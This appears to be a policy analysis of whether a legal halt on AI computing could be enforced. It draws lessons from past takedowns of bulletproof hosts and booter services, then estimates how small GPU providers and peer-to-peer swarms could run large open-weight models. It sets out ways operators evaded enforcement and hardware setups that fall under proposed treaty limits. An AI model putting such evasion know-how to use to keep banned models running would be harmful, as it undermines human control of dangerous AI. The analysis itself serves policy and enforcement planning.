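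Stark started moving its network resources to other organisations well before the sanctions. In April 2025 it transferred blocks of Russian internet addresses to UFO Hosting, a company registered in Russia that February. On 8 May, Radio Free Europe's Moldovan service, citing a leaked document, reported that Stark's two founders, the brothers Ivan and Iurie Neculiti, would be on the EU's next sanctions list. Five days later a new organisation called PQ Hosting Plus appeared in RIPE's records, and by 16 May it had taken over Stark's network number.

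The EU announced the sanctions on 20 May. Nine days later Stark's parent company, PQ.Hosting, said it had ceased to exist and that its assets and services now belonged to THE.Hosting, run by the Dutch company WorkTitans. The registry entries for UFO Hosting, PQ Hosting Plus and WorkTitans all led to the same email address.

Recorded Future concluded that the sanctions were largely ineffective and caused no lasting disruption. It based this on network records and did not count attacks before and after the sanctions. The wording of the sanctions probably helped Stark. Krebs on Security's *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025) reported that the EU had sanctioned PQ Hosting, but the list Recorded Future reproduces contains only Stark and the two brothers.

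In May 2026, almost exactly a year after the sanctions, Dutch investigators arrested two co-owners of WorkTitans and another host, MIRhosting, and seized more than 800 servers, according to daily.dev's *Netherlands Seizes 800 Servers, Arrests 2 for Aiding Cyberattacks*. The investigators accuse the two men of breaking EU law by supplying Stark. Renaming a company does not protect it from seizure, because the police take the machines whatever name is on the contract.

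### Why some hosts recovered faster

| Target | What was cut, and by whom | Fall in activity | Time to recover | Where it went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercage, September 2008 | Went offline | Brief dip in spam | 3 days | Other spammers |
| McColo, November 2008 | Internet connection, by its two suppliers | About 60% | 12 to 18 weeks | New control servers and other botnets |
| MaxiDed, May 2018 | Marketplace and its servers, by Dutch and Thai police | Not measured | Not measured | Unknown |
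| Booters, December 2018 | 15 domain names, by the FBI, with three arrests | About a third | 6 weeks, or at least 10 | At least one new domain name |
| Booters, December 2022 | 49 domain names, by the FBI, with arrests in the US and UK | 20–40% | About 6 weeks | New domain names and new booters |
| Booters, May 2023 | 13 domain names, by US authorities | No significant fall | Sites back in a median of 42 hours | New domain names |
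| Stark, May 2025 | Finances, by the EU | No lasting disruption | Renamed in 9 days | UFO Hosting and WorkTitans |

Advance warning helped Stark greatly. It had 12 days' notice from the press and seems to have expected trouble a month before that. McColo's customers evidently had no replacement ready, because they left 450,000 computers without instructions. Some booter operators kept spare domain names in case they were shut down. A treaty that gives GPU owners months to register their machines would also give anyone planning to ignore it time to prepare.

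The slowest recovery followed the loss of a supplier that many criminals shared. Several of the largest botnets had their control servers at McColo and took weeks to rebuild. MaxiDed's merchants, by contrast, spread their business over hundreds of hosting companies, so losing any one would have mattered little. Authorities planning a halt would therefore benefit from knowing which GPU clouds supply many model services and resellers.

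Repeating an action did not make it more effective, at least against the booters. Operators had learned from the first round. The median time from registering a new domain name to reopening was eight hours in December 2022, and one hour for the nine booters hit a second time. Operators had also begun to move away from American companies, which had registered 88 per cent of the domain names seized in the first round and 69 per cent in the second. The comparison is a little unfair to the police, because the least committed operators had quit after the first round, so the second was aimed mostly at people who had shown that they would come back.

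The effect of arrests is hard to separate from other factors. Collier and colleagues found that well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect on attacks, and that taking down individual booters affected them only briefly. The 2018 operation, which combined arrests with many seizures, had a longer effect. Arrests may work partly by frightening other operators. The day after the December 2022 seizures, one operator told customers that the business was too risky to continue because more police action was coming.

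The longest fall in booter attacks came from the closure of a place where booters advertised. In October 2016, after a phone call between its owner and an FBI agent, the large hacking forum HackForums closed its section for booter advertisements. Attacks fell worldwide for 13 weeks. The booters' hosting was untouched, but customers had lost the main place where they found these services. GPU marketplaces and routers have a similar role in AI, and there are far fewer of them than hosts.

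### How far the comparison applies to GPUs

Criminals' servers are cheaper and easier to replace than GPUs, which favours a halt. CORRECTIV's *Hacks and Propaganda* reports that Stark's parent company rented out part of a server for as little as €5.99 a month. On MaxiDed, the median dedicated server that allowed abuse cost $146. Sixteen of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs cost about $47,000 a month at the April 2026 price. MaxiDed's customers also had thousands of unsold servers to choose from, while GPUs were scarce in 2026.

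Hijacked computers send most of a botnet's spam, and the criminals pay nothing for them. After McColo went offline, botnet operators only had to replace a few control servers to get hundreds of thousands of machines working again. But a large AI model has to run on the GPU cloud's expensive machines. If the authorities seize them, the operator has to replace them with machines of the same kind, so physical seizure does much more damage to a GPU cloud than to a spammer.

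Lawful GPU providers are also far more likely to comply. They have registered offices, known owners and customers who expect them to obey the law, and most have never had to move their machines or change their name to avoid the police. An order to one of them could work on the first day, whereas complaints to McColo failed for a long time. Its suppliers could also put pressure on it, as McColo's network suppliers did, and a landlord might end its tenancy. A legally ordered halt should therefore cause a much larger initial fall than the 20 to 40 per cent seen with booters.

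But a provider that is willing to comply can do little if it does not know what its customers are doing. MaxiDed's suppliers were also lawful businesses, and they cut off only about a fifth of the servers rented through it before the rental ended. A GPU cloud that sells through brokers and resellers could have the same problem.

Displacement can also be easier when a service is lawful. A booter that changes its address has to tell its customers through chat channels and persuade them to trust the new site, and most customers don't come back. Of the internet addresses that visited the seized booter sites, 75 per cent visited only one, which suggests that many customers knew of no other. The customer of a lawful model service can look up a dozen competitors, and a router will pick one automatically. If the halt doesn't cover some countries, providers there can advertise openly to the displaced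 customers.

A failed AI halt could also take longer to notice. Spam arrives in millions of inboxes, and decoy machines record booter attacks as they happen, so researchers knew within weeks that both were recovering. A model running privately on rented GPUs may produce nothing an outsider can count, so authorities could believe a halt was holding after the work had resumed elsewhere.

How relevant these takedowns are to an AI halt depends on what the halt is for. If the aim is to reduce total computing power, a 60 per cent fall that wore off over three or four months, as after McColo, would be substantial, and the shortage of GPUs might make it last longer. If the aim is to stop every copy of a banned model, it matters that none of these operations stopped all of the activity, even briefly. About half of the 48 booters seized in December 2022 never came back, but if each had held a copy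 of a banned model, 25 copies would have been running again, most of them within a few days.

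## Whether small providers could run the largest models

The earlier estimates of how many copies of a model could survive a halt assumed that any 16 GPUs could run one copy. But the GPUs need enough memory to hold the model and fast enough connections to run it together. Many machines at small providers lack one or the other.

### How much memory a model needs

The memory required is the size of the weights plus some working data for each conversation:

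memory = parameters × bytes per parameter + tokens in all conversations × bytes per token

The French company Mistral AI published the weights of Mistral Large 4 on 29 October 2026, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. At 8 bits (one byte) per parameter, the model's 1.05 trillion parameters take up 1.05 terabytes. That is too much for a server with eight H100s, which has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, but it fits on a server with eight H200s, which has 1,128 gigabytes.

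Storing each parameter in 4 bits should halve the size to about 530 gigabytes, but the actual 4-bit file is about 610 gigabytes, according to Lautier's *Mistral Large 4*, probably because some parts of the model are kept at higher precision. That file would fit on the H100 server but leave only about 30 gigabytes for everything else. Mistral specifies four of Nvidia's newer GPUs, either B200s with 192 gigabytes each or B300s with 288.

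The working data lets the model continue a conversation without reprocessing all of it for every new word. If it takes 50 kilobytes per token, a conversation of 100,000 tokens takes 5 gigabytes. An H200 server holding the 8-bit weights has 78 gigabytes left, enough for 15 such conversations. With the 4-bit weights it has about 518 gigabytes left, enough for about 100, so compressing the weights is useful even on a server that can hold the 8-bit version.

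Lautier reports more heavily compressed, unofficial versions of Mistral Large 4 that take up 302 to 378 gigabytes at 2 bits per parameter and 233 gigabytes at 1 bit. These would fit on a desktop Mac with 512 gigabytes of memory, but nobody has published measurements of how much worse this compression makes the model.

### Why the whole model must be in memory

Mistral Large 4 uses only about 52 billion of its parameters for each token. Like most of the largest open-weight models, it is a "mixture of experts", in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and uses a few of them for each token. It uses four of its 128 experts for each token, plus one that it always uses.

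This saves computation but hardly any memory. Featherless, a company that hosts open-weight models, explains that nobody can predict which experts the next token will need. If a needed expert is on a disk or in the server's ordinary memory, the GPUs have to wait for it.

Serving many people at once makes the problem worse, because their tokens use different experts. If experts were chosen at random, a single token would use about 3 per cent of the 128 experts in a layer, but 100 tokens processed together would use about 96 per cent (1 − (124/128)^100). A provider therefore has to buy memory for all 1.05 trillion parameters, although the model runs at closer to the speed of a much smaller one.

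### One server, several servers or a rack

One server can hold most of the leading open-weight models:

| Model | Parameters | Weights at about 4 bits | A small system that can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | About 340 GB (calculated) | One H100 server |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 610 GB | Four B200s |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | About 890 GB | One H200 server |
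| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,561 GB | One B300 server or two H200 servers |

Each server in the table has eight GPUs. The entries for Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro come from Nvidia, whose DeepSeek figure is for a version called 0813. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is the most demanding model. vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026) estimates that it needs at least 1,680 gigabytes of memory. A server with eight B200s has 1,536, which is too little to hold the weights. Spheron (2026), a GPU rental company, says four H100 servers would also work.

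Connections matter because the GPUs in these systems share the work on every token. Commonly, each GPU calculates part of a layer, and all of them exchange results before starting the next. At 50 tokens a second, each token takes 20 milliseconds. Kimi K3 has 93 layers, which leaves about 0.2 milliseconds per layer for both the calculation and the exchange. Nvidia's NVLink connections are fast enough for this inside a server. Between servers, vLLM requires InfiniBand, a fast network made for large computing clusters. Two H200 servers connected only by an ordinary network would have enough memory for Kimi K3 but might run it very slowly. The internet is slower still, so peer-to-peer networks have to divide the work differently.

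Nvidia also sells racks in which NVLink joins 72 GPUs. Operators can spread a model's experts over more GPUs in a rack, leaving each GPU more memory for conversations. SemiAnalysis reports that rack-scale connections raised the peak output of Kimi K2.5, an earlier model, from 4,021 to 12,587 tokens per second per GPU.

Racks therefore matter more for serving customers cheaply than for running the model at all. vLLM recommends several servers to handle real traffic on Kimi K3, and Northflank, a hosting company, says Moonshot recommends clusters of 64 or more GPUs or similar chips. Small providers without that much hardware could still run the model for a few users.

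### How fast one server is

A single server is fast enough to be useful, since it can produce text far faster than anyone can read. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) reports 271 tokens a second for one user on a server with H20s, GPUs that Nvidia slowed down to comply with US export rules. The comparable figure for B300s was 383.7.

Providers normally serve many users at once, which slows the output each user gets but raises the server's total output. Lambda ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on a server with eight B200s and sent it 32 requests at a time. The server produced 912 tokens a second, or 28.5 for each request.

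Better software can get much more output from the same hardware. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* reports 255 output tokens per second per B200 when each user receives 75 a second. Eight B200s at that rate would produce 2,040 tokens a second for 27 users, more than twice Lambda's total. The two tests are not strictly comparable, because SemiAnalysis used shorter answers and had a smaller model guess the next few tokens for the large model to check. Its best result may also have come from more than one server. AMD's competing MI355X produced only 91 tokens per second per GPU, although its software may not have been tuned as thoroughly by July.

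This tuning matters a lot. PyTorch reports that SGLang, a program for running AI models, more than doubled its output on DeepSeek V4 between the model's release and June 2026, using the same type of GPU. Small providers can benefit too, because SGLang is free.

Smaller models also run well on older machines. On Lambda's H100 server, DeepSeek V4 Flash produced 1,262 tokens a second across 32 requests, slightly more than it did on a B200 server running the same program.

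Some published speeds look hundreds of times higher because they measure something other than how quickly a server writes new text. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300* reports 71,955 tokens per second per GPU, but most of those tokens are input that the server has already processed and stored. The test replays the work of AI programming agents, which send the same long text repeatedly.

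In the tests in SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison*, a rack of GB300s processed 11,814 tokens per second per chip while giving each user 107 tokens per second. H200s processed 70 per chip at the same user speed. A million tokens cost $0.054 on the rack and $4.85 on the H200s. The difference may be smaller at lower speeds, but a provider with only H200s would struggle to sell Kimi K3 at a competitive price. That would matter less during a halt, when the cheaper providers might have closed.

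### How many providers and how many users

Nobody has published the number of small providers with suitable machines. Nanos and colleagues list 209 companies without saying what hardware each has, so any estimate depends on assumptions.

After excluding the 26 companies that SemiAnalysis rated in March 2025, which hold about 90 per cent of rented capacity, 183 companies remain. Some are brokers without hardware, and others have only older or smaller machines. If a quarter to four-fifths of the 183 have at least one server that can run DeepSeek V4 Pro, that is 46 to 146 companies. Vast.ai has about 350 hosts, many with gaming cards. In *Kimi K3*, a post on its website, Vast.ai says that eight B300s can run Kimi K3 and that customers can rent this class of hardware on its marketplace, so at least a few hosts probably have powerful servers. If 5 to 20 per cent of the 350 hosts do, they add 18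 to 70 owners. The total is between about 60 and 220, with some double counting where a company also lists its machines on Vast.ai.

The number of users depends on even more assumptions. The table uses the earlier rental market estimates, in which companies outside the first 26 have the equivalent of 500,000 to 1 million H100s. By Epoch AI's method, a server with eight B200s equals about 18 H100s.

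| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Small providers' capacity, in H100-equivalents | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share in suitable servers (assumed) | 10% | 50% |
| Equivalent number of B200 servers | 2,800 | 27,800 |
| Output tokens per second per server | 912 | 2,040 |
| Average use as a share of peak (assumed) | 10% | 50% |
| Output tokens per day | 22 billion | 2.4 trillion |
| Users at 10,000 tokens a day | 2.2 million | 245 million |
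| Users at 1 million tokens a day | 22,000 | 2.4 million |

Lambda and SemiAnalysis measured these speeds for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The daily token figures are guesses: 10,000 for someone who asks a chatbot several questions, including the text the model generates while reasoning, and a million for someone who leaves AI agents working for hours. The range for average use allows for the uneven demand described earlier.

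The high estimate is more than a hundred times the low one, and most of the difference comes from assumptions about how much of the hardware is suitable and how evenly people use it. Both estimates assume that the providers drop all their other work. If only a fifth of the machines were free, they could serve between 440,000 and 49 million chatbot users.

Small providers could therefore offer a substantial chatbot service if most of these assumptions turned out in their favour. They would have much more trouble replacing the big companies' services for programming agents, which process far more text per user.

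### Keeping a few copies alive

Keeping a banned model running for a small group is far easier. It takes one owner with one suitable server, and even by the low estimate there are about 2,800 such servers. At the speed Lambda measured, a single server could work on 32 tasks at once and produce about 79 million tokens a day. That may be enough if the model is dangerous because of what it can do for a few skilled attackers.

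The cost is also manageable for a business or a criminal group. In November 2026 Spheron was charging $53.92 an hour for eight B300s, or about $39,000 for 30 days. That price is for an interruptible rental, but a guaranteed one would probably be affordable too.

The draft treaty described earlier would let anyone keep the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. An H200 counts as one H100 by Epoch's measure, because it has the same computing speed, though it has more memory. A private owner could therefore keep the server that runs DeepSeek V4 Pro, or even the two servers that run Kimi K3. To prevent people from running these models, the limit would need to be much lower, or count memory as well as speed.

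### Which models they could get

Small providers need a model's weights as well as the hardware to run it. If a closed model's weights have stayed with its developer and licensed hosts, no small provider could run it independently, however many GPUs the provider has.

If a closed model's weights leaked, hardware would probably not be much of an obstacle to running it. Developers rarely disclose the size of their closed models, but one five times as large as Kimi K3 would take up about 7.8 terabytes at 4 bits and fit on four B300 servers. A rack of 72 GB300s has about 20.7 terabytes of memory, enough for the weights of a model 13 times the size of Kimi K3 at the same precision. Software could be a bigger problem. Programs such as vLLM support open-weight models, often from the day of release, but anyone with leaked weights might have to write code for an unfamiliar design. A model built for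 Google's own chips could take even more work to run on Nvidia's.

Open-weight models are the easiest for small providers to run, although some have licence conditions. According to news.at, anyone who wants to offer Mistral Large 4 as a service needs a commercial licence from Mistral. Mistral should therefore be able to give authorities a list of its licensed hosts, but the licence cannot physically stop anyone else from running the model.

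The better open-weight models are, the more a halt loses by failing to stop them. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The average gap was 8 points on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. That is similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For example, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on its release in April 2026, and Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. The scores are uncertain by several points, so the lag for any single pair of models is very rough.

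The lag is longer for some abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for cyber capabilities, based on Z.ai's GLM-5.3. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of four to seven months for the previous version, GLM-5.2, down from six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. The US government's CAISI, which also tests AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

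Public tests may also overstate how capable open-weight models are, for instance if developers tune their models to do well on them. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and found that the public tests understated the lag by almost a factor of two. On that basis, Epoch's estimate of four months could become seven or eight. The analysis also notes that private tests may overstate the lag, because testers often run Chinese models through outside providers, which may run them badly.

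Even with this lag, the leading open-weight models can do a lot. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that the model scored 67.5 on DeepSWE, a test of programming tasks, against 70.0 for Claude Fable 5. Kimi K3 was further behind on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, with 43.5 against 53.3 without tools. Moonshot chose which tests to publish, so these comparisons may favour its model. However, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, also consider Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 capable of many of the programming and agent tasks that made Anthropic's models a commercial success. Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for about $1,000 each.

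The lag between closed and open-weight models is roughly the time authorities have to act. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous and nobody halts the training of open-weight models, small providers could be running an equally capable model within about four to eight months. Hardware would slow them only briefly, since Epoch estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer GPU catch up with the frontier within a year.

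Training new models is much harder for small providers than running existing ones, though not impossible. Epoch estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. If an H100 manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 4,000 of them, the average holding of the smallest tracked companies in the earlier example, could do this in about six weeks. Training GPT-5 would take them about 16 months, based on Epoch's speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The 4,000 GPUs would have to be in one well-connected cluster, and few small companies are likely to have all their GPUs in one place. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips in its own data centres, according to Lautier, but the model ranked only fifth among open-weight models on one general index. A cluster of that size running at full power for weeks would also be far easier for inspectors to find than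 a single server running a model.

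## How peer-to-peer networks run a model across strangers' machines

One well-equipped server can run most of the leading open-weight models, but few people own such a server. A gaming PC typically has 8 to 32 gigabytes of GPU memory, a small fraction of what the largest models need. Swarm inference gets around this limit by splitting one model across many people's computers, connected over the internet. If it worked well enough, a halt would have to cover gaming PCs as well as data centres.

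The founding example is Petals. Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues (2022), in *Petals*, built it to run BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters.

### How Petals divides a model

A language model passes each token through a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. Data centres split every layer among several GPUs, which would be far too slow over the internet. With Kimi K3's 93 layers, one 50-millisecond exchange per layer would add 4.65 seconds to every token. Petals instead gives each host several consecutive layers, so data crosses the internet only when it moves to the next host.

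BLOOM takes up 352 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, which would fill 44 GPUs with 8 gigabytes of memory each. Storing the weights in 8 bits cuts this to 22 GPUs and halves the number of trips data makes between hosts over the internet. Using 8 bits made almost no difference to BLOOM's scores on three language tests.

Each host lists its layers and speed in a directory that the hosts maintain among themselves. The user's computer, called the client, looks up who holds which layers, measures how quickly nearby hosts respond, and picks the fastest chain of hosts that covers the whole model. It turns the user's text into lists of numbers and sends them to the first host. Each host runs its layers and passes the result to the next. The client uses the final result to choose the next token, then repeats the process. After the first pass, each machine only has to send the newest token's data,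 about 24 kilobytes for a model the size of GPT-3.

Hosts can leave at any time, so the client keeps a copy of everything it has sent to each one. If a host disappears, the client finds another with the same layers and resends the data, which the new host uses to rebuild the lost working memory. Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*, using a small version of BLOOM. With 1 per cent of transfers failing, Petals, which uses this method, produced 3.38 tokens a second, against 0.18 for a system that started over after each failure. With no failures, the system that started over was faster, at 17.1 tokens a second against 11.4 for Petals.

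The hosts also fill gaps in the model. A new host takes the layers with the least capacity, and existing hosts switch layers if that would raise the swarm's output by at least 20 per cent. In a simulation of 206 participants, with about 15 to 25 online at quiet times and 100 to 110 at busy ones, these rules kept output mostly within 10 to 15 per cent of the best possible. When hosts chose their layers at random, the swarm usually had no complete chain of layers.

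Shutting down every host of one layer would therefore stop a swarm only until other hosts took over that layer. Those hosts would need the layer's weights, which gives authorities a reason to also close the sites that distribute model files.

### The delay for each token

The time to produce one token is the sum of the computing and network time at every step of the chain:

time per token = (computing₁ + network₁) + (computing₂ + network₂) + … + (computingₙ + networkₙ)

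Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, break the network part down further:

network time per hop = travel time + (users × data per user) / bandwidth

If a chain has 20 hops of 50 milliseconds each, network delay alone takes one second per token. If each host also computes for 20 milliseconds, the total is 1.4 seconds per token, and a 500-token answer takes nearly 12 minutes. Faster GPUs could save at most 0.4 seconds per token.

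The Petals tests show the same effect. Raising the round-trip time between machines from under 5 milliseconds to 100 added about 0.21 seconds per token on a chain of three hosts and 0.95 seconds on a chain of twelve, or 70 to 80 milliseconds per host. Cutting the bandwidth from 1 Gbit/s to 100 Mbit/s made hardly any difference, because the machines send each other so little data when serving one user.

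### Serving many users at once

A client can't start on the second token until it has the first, so a single user leaves most of the chain idle, and other people can use the idle hosts. If 100 people share the 20-hop chain and the hosts can keep up, the chain produces about 100 tokens in the time it takes to produce one for a single user. Each person still waits as long for their next token.

Each GPU can also process several users' tokens together, reading the weights from memory once for all of them. *Exstill* (2026) measured this on a single Nvidia B300 running a small model. One user got a token every 2.15 milliseconds, or 465 a second. With 16 users, each waited 6.35 milliseconds per token, but the GPU's total output rose to about 2,520 tokens a second.

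Bandwidth starts to matter when a network serves many users at once. Chen and colleagues split LLaMA-30B across three machines in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania and processed 32 requests together. Each transfer between machines carried 416 kilobytes, and communication took 57 per cent of the total time, compared with 18 per cent inside a data centre. On an emulated 20 Mbit/s connection, similar to a slow home line, each transfer took 269 milliseconds.

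The BloomBee system compresses the data and lets a host compute for one group of users while it sends another group's results. Together, these methods raised output by 76 per cent on the slow connection. Moving working data into ordinary memory also freed enough GPU memory for two machines to do the work of three, and total output rose by 22 per cent because the data made fewer trips between machines. Extra volunteers are therefore more useful for starting new chains than for lengthening an existing one.

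Another method reduces the network delay per token. A small model on the client's computer predicts several tokens, and the chain checks them all in one pass. If each pass yielded three tokens on average, the delay per token would fall by two-thirds. But the predicted tokens also add to the data sent on every hop, and BloomBee turned this method off on all its emulated internet connections, even at 500 Mbit/s. Those tests mostly served 32 requests at once, so the method may work better for a single user.

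### Measured speeds

| System and model | Hosts | Network | Tokens per second for each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petals, Llama 2 (70 billion) | 3 T4s | 100 ms round trip | 1.57 |
| Petals, BLOOM (176 billion) | 3 A100s | 100 ms round trip | 1.23 |
| Petals, BLOOM, ten users | 10 RTX 3090s | 100 ms round trip | 0.34 |
| Petals, BLOOM | 14 mixed servers | Europe and North America | 0.83 |
| BloomBee, LLaMA-30B, 32 requests | 3 RTX 5090s | 20 Mbit/s, emulated | About 2.1 |
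| Parallax, Qwen3-32B | 5 RTX 5090s, 2 RTX 4090s | 10 ms between machines | Not reported |

The test across two continents is the most realistic of these. It used personal and university machines, four of them behind firewalls, and generated 0.83 tokens a second. That is more than four times as fast as the best a single GPU could have done by loading BLOOM piece by piece from ordinary memory, but well below reading speed.

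The Petals project advertises higher speeds of up to 6 tokens a second for Llama 2, without giving the hardware alongside, and "hundreds of tokens/sec" for parallel work. The 14 servers reached 179 tokens a second while processing batches of existing text, which is much easier to do in parallel than writing new text.

*Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer system from the company Gradient that keeps each chain within one region and uses as few hosts as possible. In the test where it gained most over an older system called HexGen, Parallax completed 0.40 requests a second against HexGen's 0.11. If the average answer had 300 tokens, Parallax would have produced about 120 tokens a second in total. The test used machines in data centres only 10 milliseconds apart, although the abstract describes them as volunteers' computers. Home users would probably get slower results.

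These systems have no common ranking. *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026) describes a system that divides models among PCs with Intel graphics, but does not compare it with Petals and Parallax because they run on different hardware.

Petals seems to have stalled. In June 2026, the software directory Ecosyste.ms showed that nobody had updated the project's main code for over a year. Researchers still build on Petals. BloomBee extends it, and *Optimizing Resource Allocation for Geographically-Distributed Inference by Large Language Models* (2025) uses Petals to study where to place layers and how to route requests.

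### Networks that do not split the model

Many networks that call themselves decentralized send each request to one host, which runs a complete model. On AI Horde, a volunteer network for generating images and text, a separate machine processes each request. Volunteers' machines fetch jobs from a central service and earn their owners points called kudos, which give the owners priority for their own requests. *Trust, but verify* (2025) likewise describes each node of the Gaia network as answering whole requests.

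Networks in which every host has a full copy of the weights avoid the delay between hosts, but they can't run a model that is too big for any one member's machine. They are also harder to stop, because each host can keep running the model alone, whereas a Petals host has only a few layers and needs other hosts for the rest.

Newer models have made it less necessary to split a model across PCs. BLOOM uses all its parameters for every token, so a PC that kept them in ordinary memory would need at least 5.5 seconds per token just to move them to the GPU. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion for each token. At 4 bits each, the same connection could move those 6.5 gigabytes in 0.2 seconds. *FreeToken* (2026) uses ordinary memory and the main processor alongside the GPU, and served a 433-gigabyte model on a workstation whose only GPU had 96 gigabytes of memory.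 For a single user, one such machine may well be faster than a long chain of strangers' PCs.

### Checking what hosts return

A host that earns rewards can save money by cheating. *NanoZK* (2026) lists three ways: running a cheaper model, storing the right model at lower precision, and returning a stored answer. When a model is split across hosts, one false result can make all the later results wrong.

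The simplest check is to send the same request through two separate chains and compare the results, but this doubles the computation. Borzunov and colleagues also suggest having trusted computers send disguised test requests and ban hosts that fail. If a host falsifies one answer in ten, 20 tests have an 88 per cent chance of catching it (1 − 0.9²⁰). Each test takes about as much computation as an ordinary request, and the method works only if the host can't tell the tests from real requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that a provider can recognise known test questions and answer only those honestly, and that swapping models at random makes statistical tests much weaker.

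A method that takes less computation is to have the host send a compact fingerprint of its intermediate results. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) detected every change of model, prompt or precision in its tests, with no false alarms. The checker needs a copy of the model, but checking is much faster than the original run because all the tokens in the finished text can be processed together. *VeriLLM* (2025) reports an overhead of about 1 per cent for a similar approach that checks a random sample of the work.

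Mathematical proofs that a host ran the right model take far more computation. *Trust, but verify* gives a figure of 13 minutes for proving a single run of a model with 13 billion parameters. Secure processors, which can certify the software they are running, are more practical. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* considers them the most robust option. *Trust, but verify* objects that they can halve processing speed and don't prove that the certified model is the one answering users. It favours comparing hosts with one another and penalising those that differ from the rest.

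Authorities enforcing a halt could disrupt an open swarm by joining it and returning false results, but a swarm that checks results well would ban them quickly. The same checks could also help inspectors confirm that a licensed provider had used a permitted model for a particular answer, though not that its other GPUs were idle.

These output checks don't keep the user's text private. Whoever hosts the model's first layers can reconstruct that text, so Borzunov and colleagues advise people with sensitive data to use only hosts they trust or to set up a private swarm.

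### How many volunteers there are

The largest swarm of real machines in the tests above had 14 servers. The Petals test with 206 participants was a simulation. There seems to be no published record of how many hosts Petals' public swarm has had, and AI Horde's introduction for volunteers gives no number either. According to Ecosyste.ms, 9,788 people have bookmarked the Petals code, but anyone can do that without contributing a GPU.

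Authorities could count the hosts in a public swarm. Petals has a public monitor, which hosts use to check that others can reach them before they announce that they are online. An investigator could also read the directory that clients use. Some hosts connect through relays, which might hide their addresses, and a private swarm would not appear in the public directory.

### What volunteers could sustain without data centres

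Suppose every volunteer has a 24-gigabyte gaming GPU with 20 gigabytes free for weights, and each hop takes 50 milliseconds. The table counts one hop per host and ignores computing time:

| Model | Weights at about 4 bits | Hosts in one chain | Seconds per token | Time for 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 142 GB (calculated) | 8 | 0.4 | 7 minutes |
| Mistral Large 4 | 610 GB | 31 | 1.6 | 26 minutes |
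| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 890 GB | 45 | 2.3 | 38 minutes |
| Kimi K3 | 1,561 GB | 79 | 4.0 | 66 minutes |

A chain of 45 hosts is three times as long as the one in the real Petals test, and it would need spare hosts because volunteers can leave. If each volunteer had a 1 per cent chance of leaving in any hour, the chance that all 45 stayed for the hour would be 64 per cent. Keeping two or three copies of every layer would take 90 to 135 volunteers.

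A thousand volunteers could form 22 chains for DeepSeek V4 Pro. With 32 users per chain, the chains would produce about 310 tokens a second in total, a third of what Lambda measured on one server with eight B200s. If every host were kept busy, passing on 32 users' tokens every 50 milliseconds, the total could in theory reach 14,000 tokens a second, about as much as 15 such servers produce. Many home connections would be too slow for this, since even LLaMA-30B, a much smaller model, would need about 67 Mbit/s in each direction.

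Running every chain at full capacity would not shorten anyone's wait. The chatbot user assumed earlier would still wait more than six hours for a day's 10,000 tokens, and an AI agent that needs a million tokens would wait 26 days. Guessing several tokens ahead or choosing hosts in the same city might make this several times faster, but volunteers with gaming PCs still could not replace the services that programmers and businesses use.

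Small clouds could use the same technique much more effectively because they would need far fewer hops. Two companies with one H200 server each could hold Kimi K3 between them. Two hops of 50 milliseconds would add only 0.1 seconds per token, so a user might get several tokens a second. This is only a calculation, but it means that limiting how many GPUs anyone may keep in one place would not reliably limit the size of model they could run.

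Volunteers would do best with models that fit on one machine. These models don't need a chain of machines, run at normal speed and keep working if every other volunteer leaves. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that they match the best models of about a year earlier. If a halt covered models of that size, authorities would have to enforce it on individual PCs, and shutting down the peer-to-peer networks would make little difference.

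## Who can stop a token-paid inference network

Volunteer swarms have stayed small, partly because hosts earn little or nothing. Token-paid networks pay their hosts in a cryptocurrency that the network issues. Supporters often claim that nobody can switch such a network off, because no single company owns the machines. The best-known example is Bittensor, founded in 2019. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) quotes Bittensor's founding document, which describes hosts who can "exist globally and anonymously".

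Bittensor keeps its accounts on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers store and check. Bittensor consists of "subnets", each a market for one kind of AI work. Chutes is a subnet for inference. Its hosts, called miners, run the models, and validators check and score the miners' work. A validator's influence depends on its stake, the amount of Bittensor's token (TAO) that it and its backers have committed.

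### One request through Chutes

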